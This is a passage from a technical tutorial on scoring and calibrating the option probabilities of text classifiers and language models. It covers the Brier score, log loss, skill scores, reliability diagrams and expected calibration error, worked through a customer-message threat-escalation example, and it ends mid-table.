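As with a classification head, the numbers are meaningless until the new layer is trained. Training on many different lists teaches the model to judge how well an option's description fits a text, but that skill may not carry over to a new task. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) quotes the makers' figure of 36% accuracy for the general version of Laya on questions about four business workflows, which is below the 46% from always choosing the most common answer. A version fine-tuned on those workflows reached 77% in Nandakishore's own test, but this measures agreement with another language model, which supplied the reference answers.

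The model doesn't have to generate the label, so an option isn't penalized for having a long name or common synonyms. But the encoder processes the wording, so "threat of harm" and "abusive message" may get different logits for the same text. An option's position in the list can also affect its logit.

### Comparing vectors

Another method turns the message (with the question, if there is one) into one vector and each option's description into another. An option's score is the similarity of the two vectors, often the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. The developer computes the option vectors once and reuses them for every message, so scoring a message takes little compute even with thousands of options.

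Before the model is trained on the task, a cosine measures only how alike two texts are. It has no natural scale as a logit, so the probabilities depend on a scaling factor the developer picks. Suppose the four cosines are 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.40. Softmax turns them into 27%, 26%, 25% and 22%. If the developer first divides the cosines by 0.05, the result is 59%, 26%, 14% and 1%. The developer needs labelled messages to tell which result is closer to the truth.

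Label wording is again the main source of bias. A customer who writes "you'll regret this" uses none of the words in "threat of harm", so a fuller description with typical phrases may work better than the label alone. Word frequency and spelling matter less than in label scoring, because the model compares whole texts.

### Asking for a number in words

A developer can also ask a generative model to write its probabilities, for example "refund 70%, account access 25%". This works with any service that returns text. But unless the model has been trained to do this, it generates the numbers like any other text. Round figures such as 80% and 90% are common in the human writing it learned from, so it may repeat them regardless of the message. The wording of the request can also change the answer, and the four numbers may not add up to 100%.

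Estienne and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Tian and others used this method on quiz questions. The stated probabilities had a smaller calibration error than the baseline but a worse Brier score, because they separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

The developer can also run the same prompt many times and count the labels instead of asking for a number. If the model answers directly, the counts give only a rough estimate of the label probabilities described above. A label with a 3% probability will be missing from 20 answers more than half the time, so the method works poorly for rare threats.

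### Problems with the returned numbers

As Ollama's example showed, a field called "confidence" may hold the entropy measure 1 − H/H_max instead of the top option's probability. That measure also depends on the number of options. With two options at 60% and 40%, it gives 0.03. If the developer adds two more options and both get 0%, the value rises to 0.51, although the top option is still at 60%. Willison reports that Jev also returns a separate confidence score for choice questions. Taking the largest value in the probability vector, as Nandakishore did for Laya, is safer.

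Hosted services may also return values of exactly 0 or 1. On 6 October 2026, Willison asked OpenAI Decisions whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned 0.0. The question was easy, so the 0.0 could be a very small probability after rounding. According to Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, Willison wrote in a note of 11 November that yes/no answers from Jev and OpenAI come back as either 1.0 or 0.0, whereas a video test of Gemini produced intermediate values such as 0.92 and 0.05.

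The claim is too strong for Jev. In September Willison had described its yes/no answer as a number between 0 and 1, and nearly two thirds of the scores that Zhuang and colleagues got from it were strictly between 0 and 1. The pelican example is too little evidence to support the claim for OpenAI. Gemini's intermediate values don't show that it is better calibrated, since a 0.92 can be just as overconfident as a 1.0.

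The difference still matters to a company that switches services. A program that acts only when the answer equals 1.0 may stop acting with Gemini, so Owen advises checking every threshold and equality test. Exact zeros also limit recalibration, because a probability of zero corresponds to a logit of minus infinity, which stays the same when divided by a temperature. Rounding to two decimals can also hide which side of a threshold a message is on. If the threshold is 0.01, the service returns 0.01 for anything between 0.005 and 0.015. A developer who runs an open model can avoid this by reading the logits directly.

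A missing "none of these" option causes errors that no rounding rule can fix. In the warehouse job example, suppose the developer adds this option and its product is 0.0312. It then gets 80% of the total, and refund falls from 51% to 10%. The option should also appear in the prompt, because a model that hasn't seen it is unlikely to produce those words.

A softmax head needs a fifth output for "none of these" and off-topic messages to train on. These messages are hard to collect because they can be about anything. A head with one sigmoid per option doesn't need the fifth output, since it can give all four options a low probability, but it still needs off-topic examples to learn when to do so.

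## Computing the Brier score

Once a classifier gives a probability for every option, a developer can use messages with known answers to measure how good those probabilities are. The most common measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). The scoring systems of the time often tempted forecasters to "hedge", announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

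### Two options and many options

For a yes/no question, such as whether a message contains a threat, let q be the stated probability of "yes" and let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The score for one message is

(q − y)²

and the score for a test set is the average over its messages. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. A classifier that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

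Brier's original formula covers any number of options. For one message it is

Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. This version runs from 0 to 2, and a classifier scores 2 when it puts all its probability on one wrong option. With two options it gives exactly twice the yes/no score, because the same error counts once for each option.

Here are the scores for outputs A and B from the threshold example.

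| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Technical fault | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Threat of harm | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Account access | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Score if refund is correct** | 0.0146 | 0.355 |
| **Score if threat of harm is correct** | 1.7546 | 0.955 |

If the message was a refund request, output A scores 0.10² + 0.06² + 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.0146. If it was a threat, the errors are 0.90 on refund and 0.97 on threat of harm, and the total is 1.7546. For a group of messages containing only refund requests and threats, giving every message output A produces a lower average score than giving every message output B only if fewer than about 30% are threats.

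Papers use the name "Brier score" for several different formulas. Some divide Brier's sum by the number of options. Others, including *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), compare only the confidence in the chosen answer with whether that answer was correct. If output A turns out to be a threat, its score is 1.75 by Brier's formula, 0.44 after dividing by four, and 0.81 by the confidence version. The confidence version doesn't account for how a classifier spreads the rest of its probability. Under that version, output B scores 0.25 whether the message was a refund request or a threat.

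Yousefiramandi and Cooney report a score of 0.232 for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B that chooses among five options. If the options are equally common, a program that always gives each one a probability of 20% scores 0.80 by Brier's formula, so 0.232 would be a good result. If that formula's result is divided by five, the same program scores 0.16, and 0.232 would be worse than ignoring the text. Readers therefore can't interpret a paper's scores unless it states its formula or at least the score of such a constant program.

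### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose a message is a threat with true probability p, and the classifier states q. With probability p the score is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so only stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. With more options, the same calculation applies to each, and the expected total is Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

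Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the classifier states the true probability. (They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better in their formulas.) The average absolute error |q − y| is not strictly proper, though it looks as sensible as the squared error, which is. If 10% of some messages are threats, the expected absolute error is 0.18 for a classifier that states 10% and 0.10 for one that states 0%. A developer who minimised it on these messages would get a classifier that never warns of a threat.

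The term p(1 − p) remains even when the probabilities are perfect. It is 0.25 for a message that is equally likely to be a threat or not, and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a score of exactly 0 on real data is therefore a warning sign. It requires every probability to be 0 or 1 and every answer to be right, which suggests overfitting or a mistake in the test.

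### Comparison with log loss

Log loss is also strictly proper. For one message it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct option.

| Correct option | Log loss, A | Log loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Threat of harm | 3.51 | 1.61 |

The two measures differ most when the correct option gets a probability near zero. Suppose the message was a threat, and output A gave threat a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.03 and added the difference to refund. The Brier score would rise only from 1.75 to 1.87, while log loss would rise from 3.5 to 9.2. At a probability of exactly zero, log loss is infinite.

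Log loss is a problem for services that round their output, because a single wrong 0 or 1 makes the average infinite. Zhuang and colleagues got 158 of these errors from Jev. Programs usually avoid infinite values by replacing 0 with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. With 10⁻⁷, the 158 errors alone would add 0.91 to the average over all 2,786 passages, and with 10⁻¹⁵ they would add 1.96. Each error adds exactly 1 to the total yes/no Brier score, so together they raise the average by 0.06 under either choice.

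Log loss also ignores how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. If refund is correct and has a probability of 0.50, log loss is 0.69 however the other 0.50 is divided. The Brier score is 0.355 for output B but would be 0.50 if the other 0.50 were all on technical fault. Both scores are valid because each is lowest on average for the true probabilities, but they can rank two imperfect classifiers differently.

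### The link to decision costs

The Brier score has a direct interpretation in terms of the cost thresholds the company uses to decide whether to escalate a message. Suppose a needless escalation costs t and a missed threat costs 1 − t. These costs add up to 1, so the threshold c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss) equals t, and the company escalates when q is above t.

Now average the cost of one message over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the message is a threat, the company misses it whenever t is above q, which costs

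∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − q)² / 2

If it is harmless, the company escalates it needlessly whenever t is below q, at a cost of

∫ from 0 to q of t dt = q² / 2

Doubling these results gives (1 − q)² and q², the two possible values of the yes/no Brier score. The score is therefore twice the average decision loss when every threshold between 0 and 1 counts equally. Gneiting and Raftery trace this result to a general theorem by Mark Schervish, which describes proper scores for yes/no questions as different ways of weighting the thresholds.

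Log loss weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. The weight is about 22 at the company's threshold of 1/21, compared with 4 at a threshold of 0.5. Log loss suits rare and serious options better than the Brier score in one respect, because it counts errors at low thresholds more heavily. In the Brier score, thresholds below 0.1 together make up only a tenth of the average.

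Hoessly takes an example from earlier work that shows how much the weighting can matter. An event has a true probability of 10%, and one model gives it 0% while another gives it 25%. The expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the first model does slightly better. If the event is a message being a threat, the company would ignore the message using the first model and escalate it using the second. At the company's costs, as calculated earlier, ignoring a message with a 10% chance of being a threat is more than twice as expensive as escalating it. A company that knows its costs should calculate the average cost at its own threshold as well as the Brier score.

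### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two classifiers can have the same Brier score for different reasons. A standard way to separate these reasons comes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which scikit-learn's guide cites. The method puts all cases with the same stated probability into one group. For group g, let n_g be its size, q_g the stated probability and o_g the share of cases where the answer was yes. Let N be the total number of cases and o the overall share of yes answers. Then

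Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ_g (n_g/N)(q_g − o_g)²
- resolution = Σ_g (n_g/N)(o_g − o)²
- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite its name, and 0 is perfect. Resolution measures how far the groups' true frequencies are from the overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the data, so it is the same for every classifier tested on them.

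Take 100 yes/no questions. The classifier answers 0.9 on 50 of them and 0.2 on the rest.

| Stated probability | Cases | Yes answers | Observed frequency | Squared calibration gap | Squared distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |

Half of the questions have the answer yes, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Reliability is the average of 0.01 and 0, which is 0.005, and resolution is 0.09. The score is 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165. Calculating it directly gives the same result. The squared errors add up to 8.5 in the first group and 8.0 in the second, and 16.5 / 100 questions = 0.165.

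Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.160, the lowest that recalibrating these two values can achieve. To lower it further, the classifier has to get better at separating yes from no, which requires more informative input, better training or a better model.

With more than two options, a developer can calculate the three parts for each option and add them up. Grouping cases by the whole probability vector is stricter. For the 300 ambiguous messages in the earlier example, the option-by-option reliability is zero, but grouped by vector it is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The classifier scores 0.50, while a classifier that stated 70% and 30% would score 0.42. The overall Brier score includes errors that checking each option separately misses.

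The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if all cases in a group have the same stated probability. Most classifiers rarely repeat a value, so developers group similar probabilities, and the sum can then be off. If all 100 questions go in one group, the average stated probability is 0.55 and the parts add up to 0.2525 instead of 0.165, because the grouping hides the classifier's ability to separate the questions. Very small groups inflate the reliability term by chance. Even with 50 questions in each group, a perfectly calibrated classifier that answered 0.9 and 0.2 would show a reliability of about 0.0025 on average, half the value in the example.

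### A lower score does not by itself mean better calibration

A classifier that outputs 0.5 for all 100 questions is perfectly calibrated, since half the answers are yes. Its reliability and resolution terms are both 0, so its Brier score is 0.25. The classifier above is less well calibrated but has a lower score of 0.165.

The Brier score rises both with miscalibration and with a poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as *Wired for Overconfidence* explains. According to scikit-learn's guide, a model with a lower score may even be worse calibrated if it is much better at telling them apart. Research papers still often describe a lower score as a sign of better calibration, as *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does. That paper also reports that its method brings average confidence closer to accuracy. This is more direct evidence of better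 calibration, although overconfidence on some questions can cancel out underconfidence on others in an average.

The confusion is most likely when two models differ in accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that always reports the same confidence q and is right in a share a of cases. Its Brier score, in the confidence version, is

q² + a(1 − 2q)

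A model with confidence q = 0.9 and an accuracy of 90% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. If its accuracy rises to 95% while its confidence stays at 0.9, it becomes underconfident by five points, but its score improves to 0.05.

A lower Brier score does mean better calibration when a correction changes the stated probabilities but keeps the same groups of cases together. Resolution and uncertainty then stay the same, so any fall in the score must come from reliability. Zhuang and colleagues applied a two-parameter correction of this kind to Jev's relevance scores, so the lower Brier score it produced came entirely from better calibration.

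Even if you know the amount of calibration error, you can tell little about its direction. Hoessly simulated 1,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.166. Adding 0.1 to every prediction raised the median to 0.176, and so did randomly adding or subtracting 0.1. The first change made the predictions nearly ten percentage points too high on average, while the second left them right on average. A company that used the first set of predictions to estimate how many threats to expect would badly overestimate the number, and it couldn't detect the problem from the Brier score.

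In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos recommend proper scores for judging the overall quality of a system's probabilities, and calibration measures for diagnosing problems during development.

### Skill scores and rare options

The Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how common each category is. If 5% of messages belong to a category, a program that always predicts 5% scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. That looks much better than the 0.165 of the classifier above, but the program's prediction doesn't depend on the message.

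The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing a classifier with such a constant program:

skill = 1 − (classifier's Brier score / constant program's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the constant program, and a negative value means worse. The program that always answers 5% has a skill of 0. The classifier in the 100-question example has a skill of 1 − 0.165/0.25 = 0.34. In an example from Brier's original paper, a forecaster gave the probability of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. The forecasts scored 0.19, while always stating 30% would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill was 0.55. The yes/no formula halves both scores, so it gives the same skill.

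*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that, before fine-tuning, small language models had Brier scores of about 0.25 to 0.26 when predicting which of two research ideas would do better, which is no better than always answering 50%. After fine-tuning they scored between 0.16 and 0.21, which corresponds to a skill between 0.16 and 0.36 relative to that baseline. But some of the models trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) still had large calibration errors in their worst confidence group, between 0.31 and 0.87, so a model with a good average score can still give very bad probabilities in one part of the range.

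Rare options contribute little to a Brier score that covers all options. On the company's messages, the constant program with 45%, 30%, 24% and 1% has a Brier score of 0.65, and threat of harm contributes only 0.0099 of it. A classifier could get much better at recognising refunds and technical faults, get worse at recognising threats, and still have a better total score. The company should therefore calculate a separate yes/no score and skill for threats.

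The second result from Yousefiramandi and Cooney needs the same care. Their classifier for 14 separate yes/no labels had an average score of 0.019, against 0.232 for the one with five options. They explain the low figure by the many labels that don't apply to a typical document. If each label applied to one document in 14, always stating that frequency would score about 0.066. Always stating the frequencies of five equally common options would score 0.80 under Brier's formula. Relative to these baselines, both classifiers would have a skill of about 0.71, although one score is 12 times the other. They also conclude that the 14 outputs can be used with thresholds without recalibration. The low average is weak support for that, because it shows little about the few cases where a rare label does apply.

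Skill has limits too, because a low value can mean either a poor classifier or a question that the text doesn't answer. Hoessly compared models of osteoporosis and smoking in data where 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. A biased osteoporosis model scored 0.064 and a perfect smoking model scored 0.168, so the raw scores ranked the worse model first. Converting them to skill gives about 0.02 and 0.13, which puts the models in the right order. But 0.13 is still low, even though nobody could improve the smoking model, because the available information didn't predict smoking very well.

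Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even if the underlying score is. The constant program's score depends on the test outcomes, so an error counts for more in a sample where that score is low. A forecaster can gain slightly by shifting the probabilities towards what would be right in such samples. This gain becomes negligible with many cases. Two classifiers tested on the same messages always rank in the same order by skill as by Brier score.

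### The Balanced Brier Score

High accuracy can also hide poor probabilities. *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large language models, fine-tuned to classify texts, with logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features of the text and converts the sum to a probability. The language models chose the right label more often but were markedly overconfident. Yet the Brier score and the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) sometimes made them look better calibrated than logistic regression.

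Fonseca and colleagues treat logistic regression as a well-calibrated baseline, which scikit-learn's guide partly supports. Training without a penalty on large weights makes the average prediction match the average outcome on the training data, and the method tends to be well calibrated when its assumptions fit the data. This doesn't guarantee calibration on every text dataset, so the calibration curves that Fonseca and colleagues also examined are important additional evidence.

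Invented figures show how the masking works. Each classifier here gives the same confidence on every message.

| | Fine-tuned model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 4 points | 5 points |
| Squared error when right | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |
| Squared error when wrong | 0.9801 | 0.5625 |
| Brier score (confidence version) | 0.049 | 0.163 |
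| Score with right and wrong answers weighted equally | 0.490 | 0.313 |

The fine-tuned model has the smaller gap and the lower Brier score, but it makes five times as many mistakes as its confidence implies, and it gives each wrong answer a probability close to 1. These mistakes hardly affect the two standard measures because there are so few of them.

Fonseca and colleagues propose the Balanced Brier Score to make such errors visible. It balances the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each group of similar confidence. On this score, both the small and the large language models were much worse calibrated than the usual measures suggested, and the calibration curves showed the same. The last row of the table uses the simplest form of balancing, which gives half the weight to correct predictions and half to incorrect ones. This reverses the ranking of the two classifiers.

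However, this kind of reweighting makes the score improper for the original frequencies. Suppose correct answers have weight w₁ and wrong answers have weight w₀. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected weighted score is w₁p(1 − q)² + w₀(1 − p)q². It is lowest when

q / (1 − q) = (w₁ / w₀) × p / (1 − p)

The best confidence q equals the true probability p only if the two weights are the same. Any extra weight on wrong answers puts the best q below p. With half the weight on each kind of answer in every group, the best q is 0.5 regardless of accuracy. Lowering the confidence of the fine-tuned model in the table to 0.95 would make it perfectly calibrated, but its balanced score would still be 0.453. Logistic regression would still have the better score, 0.313, although it is less accurate and underconfident. Less extreme weights would reduce this effect but not remove it.

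The same formula applies when a developer gives extra weight to a rare class. If threats make up 1% of messages and the developer weights them to count as much as all the others together, w₁/w₀ is 99. A message with a 3% chance of being a threat then gets the best expected score at a stated probability of about 75%. That probability would be calibrated if half of all messages were threats. To get one that is calibrated for the actual messages, the developer has to divide the odds by 99.

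Yang and colleagues use a related adjustment to compare models with different accuracy. In 40 comparisons between models, the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its calibration error tended to be relative to the other model's (correlation −0.67). One of their three remedies reweights the more accurate model's right and wrong answers to match the other model's accuracy. After this reweighting, many apparent advantages in calibration shrink or reverse.

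Some of those reversals may come from the adjustment itself. For example, suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, one with 90% confidence and accuracy and the other with 70%. Reweighting the first model's answers to 70% accuracy gives it a Brier score of 0.25 and a calibration gap of 20 points, while the second has a score of 0.21 and no gap. The first model scores worse only because it was more accurate before the reweighting. Balanced and accuracy-matched scores are useful for checking how confident a model is when it makes mistakes. The ordinary Brier score is a better guide for choosing or training a model, with the errors reported separately.

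### Comparing two classifiers

A Brier score depends partly on which messages are in the test set. In one of Hoessly's simulations, every prediction equaled the true probability, and the median score was 0.167. With 300 cases, 95% of the scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190, and with 1,000 they fell between 0.154 and 0.179. Adding random errors of up to 20 percentage points to the predictions raised the median to only 0.179. If the two sets of predictions were tested on different sets of 300 cases, the worse predictions could easily get the better score.

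Testing both classifiers on the same messages removes much of this noise, because an ambiguous message tends to raise both scores. The usual method is a paired bootstrap:

1. Calculate both classifiers' Brier scores for each message and take the difference.
2. Draw as many messages as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
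4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the range excludes zero, chance in the selection of messages is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

In the 100-question example, changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.160. The bootstrap range for this difference of 0.005 runs from about −0.006 to 0.017, so 100 questions are too few to show that the change helps. About 500 would be enough if the frequencies stayed the same. Without pairing the scores by question, the comparison would need far more questions, because with 100 the 95% margin on the first score alone is about ±0.055.

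The bootstrap assumes the messages are independent. If some customers wrote several times, the developer should draw customers instead of messages and include every message from each customer drawn. For the skill score, the developer has to recalculate the constant program's score in every repetition. The bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of labelled threats.

Fine-tuning also adds variation, since two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers if they use different random seeds. A bootstrap on one trained copy of each model compares only those two copies, so a developer who wants to know which training method is better should train several copies with each method and check whether the difference in Brier score is consistent.

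## Measuring calibration with reliability diagrams and calibration error

A Brier score reflects both calibration and the classifier's ability to separate cases. To measure calibration alone, a developer compares the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies.

### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on held-out messages. For each one, record the confidence and whether the top option was right.
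2. Sort the messages into groups of similar confidence, called bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8.
3. Calculate the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
4. Plot accuracy against average confidence, with one point per bin.
5. Average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of messages.

The plot is called a reliability diagram. The points for a calibrated classifier lie close to the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The scikit-learn guide adds a histogram of the number of cases in each bin, so readers can see which points depend on few cases.

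The average from the last step is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_g (n_g/N) × |a_g − c_g|

Here n_g is the number of messages in bin g, a_g their accuracy, c_g their average confidence and N the total number of messages.

In the Brier decomposition example, the classifier gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half of the 100 yes/no questions and 0.2 on the rest. A probability of 0.2 for "yes" means answering "no" with a confidence of 0.8.

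| Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A program that answers 0.5 to every question is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. That is better than the classifier's ECE, although the program's Brier score is worse (0.25 against 0.165). ECE is not a proper score, so a developer who chose models by ECE alone could pick the constant program. ECE should always appear next to a Brier score or log loss.

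Papers also define ECE differently. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the square root of the average squared gap, which is 0.071 in the example. Without the square root, the result is 0.005, the reliability term of the Brier score.

For yes/no questions, some papers, including *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), group the cases by the probability of "yes" instead of by confidence. Both groupings give the same result in the example, but they can differ. Suppose a classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on 50 questions, of which 80% are yes, and 0.1 on another 50, of which none are. Its confidence is always 0.9 and its accuracy is 90%, so the ECE based on confidence is 0. Grouped by the probability of "yes", each half is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

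### How the choice of bins changes the result

Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a classifier gives 100 messages a confidence of 0.72 and is right on 82 of them, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.78 and is right on 68. A bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 75%, so the gap is zero. If the bin is split at 0.75, each half has a gap of 0.10.

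Narrower bins reveal more of these errors, but they contain fewer messages, which makes their accuracies less certain. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) calculated the calibration error of the open model Laya with several binning rules. The error, averaged over four groups of questions, rose steadily from 0.133 with 5 bins to 0.156 with 20. ECE values calculated with different numbers of bins are therefore hard to compare.

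The estimated calibration error also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Fine-tuned classifiers often give most messages a confidence above 0.9, so bins of equal width put nearly all of them in the top bin, grouping 0.91 with 0.999. Bins with equal numbers of messages divide this crowded range more finely, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they give less biased estimates. To choose the number of bins, they propose adding equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

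Some papers report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin. It is much less stable than the average gap, because the worst bin often contains only a few cases. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The ECE was 0.072, but the gap in the worst bin averaged 0.539 and varied by about 0.11 between training runs.

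Removing the bins doesn't solve the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove that no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible classifier. For example, a classifier's probabilities might all lie close to 0.5 and never repeat exactly. Every question might really have a 50% chance of being a yes, or the exact value might determine the answer, so that 0.5013 always means yes and 0.5014 always means no. With one outcome per value, test data can't distinguish the two cases. But the squared calibration error is 0 in the first and about 0.25 in the second, so any estimate is off by about 0.125 or more in one of them, however large the test set.

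Real classifiers rarely behave so erratically, and estimates work well if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure called rankECE that needs no bins:

1. Sort the cases by stated probability.
2. Calculate each case's error, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability.
3. Multiply each error by the next one in the list and average the products.

If the classifier is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average out to zero. If it is overconfident in some range, the errors there tend to have the same sign, so the average is positive. In tests on simulated data and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, rankECE came closer to the true squared error than the binned estimate did.

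### Chance gaps in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose 50 messages have a confidence of 0.8, and each really has an 80% chance of being sorted correctly. On average 40 are right, but the number varies by chance. The standard deviation of the accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

For a roughly normal quantity, the average distance from the mean is about 0.80 times the standard deviation (the exact factor for a normal distribution is √(2/π)). The average gap is therefore 0.80 × 0.057 ≈ 0.045.

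ECE uses absolute gaps, so a chance gap in one bin can't offset a gap in another. A calibrated classifier tested on 500 messages in ten such bins still has an average ECE of about 0.045. If the developer splits the same messages into 20 bins, the average rises to 0.064. With ten bins, the developer would need about 10,000 messages to bring the average down to 0.01.

The ECE of 0.05 from the 100 questions is no evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gave the same probabilities would have an average ECE of 0.04, and it would reach at least 0.05 about one time in three.

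Roelofs and colleagues found that the upward bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. The study tested this on ten image classifiers by comparing the method chosen using ECE with the one chosen using a more careful estimate of the true error. Standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins led to the same method for three of the ten classifiers, and the version with the adaptive number of bins did for seven.

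One remedy is to subtract the error expected from chance. This is simplest with squared gaps, where chance adds about a(1 − a)/(n − 1) for a bin with accuracy a and n cases. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.2 / 49 = 0.0033 for each bin. The debiased squared error is therefore 0.005 − 0.0033 = 0.0017, about a third of the original.

The other common remedy is to simulate the chance floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on the same test set:

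1. Take the confidence c of each test message and mark the answer as right with probability c.
2. Compute the ECE of these simulated results with the same bins.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Compare the measured ECE with the average of the simulated values or with their 95th percentile.

Khan and Misri set the floor at the 95th percentile. On 25 yes/no questions, Laya was right 96% of the time with an average confidence of 84%, which looks like underconfidence. But the ECE was 0.154, below the floor of 0.195, so 25 questions are too few to tell. An ECE below the floor doesn't show that a model is calibrated, since small samples can hide large errors. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) used the floor in a pass-or-fail test of Laya on questions with 12 options. Laya failed clearly, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 74%.

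*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the upward bias by measuring calibration error as the improvement that recalibration can bring. In the 100-question example, the error is 0.005, the amount by which the Brier score falls when 0.9 is changed to 0.8. V-ECE fits a correction on part of the test data and measures the improvement on the rest. On average, a poor correction can only make the estimate too low. The method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

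To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 real yes/no classifiers for tabular data and drew new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13% to 34%. But for the average absolute gap on yes/no questions, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with standard V-ECE. V-ECE was significantly more accurate than smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby predictions and measures a slightly different quantity. With more than two options, V-ECE was clearly the best of the five methods tested, though it still recovered only about 70% of the true absolute error.

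Equal-count bins and a chance floor are good enough for a yes/no question. The more elaborate estimator is worth the effort when a developer needs to check the whole probability vector.

### Options other than the top one

ECE based on confidence uses only the top option's probability, so it leaves out almost all the probabilities near 0.048 that the company's threat alert depends on.

To measure the per-option calibration error, the developer groups the messages by the predicted probability of one option and compares that probability with the share of messages in each group for which the option is correct. Trojan and Gebala describe the usual summary, which averages the results over all options.

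For a rare option, this average can still be small when the errors are serious. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain threats. The classifier gives 300 messages a 0.02 probability of being threats, but 10% of them are. Its probabilities for the other 9,700 are correct. The calibration error for threats is 300/10,000 × 0.08 = 0.0024. Yet, as in the earlier example of overconfidence, the company ignores all 300 messages when it should escalate them.

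Ten equal-width bins would hide the cause, because 0.02 and the company's threshold both fall in the lowest one. Boundaries at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 (with each bin including its upper boundary) would show that the 300 messages contain five times as many threats as predicted. Trojan and Gebala also list a variant that leaves out very small probabilities. If the other 9,700 messages all have a probability below 0.01, this variant gives the full gap of 0.08.

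### Errors that cancel between groups

Groups of questions can have errors in opposite directions at the same confidence. Here is an invented test set with two kinds of question.

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
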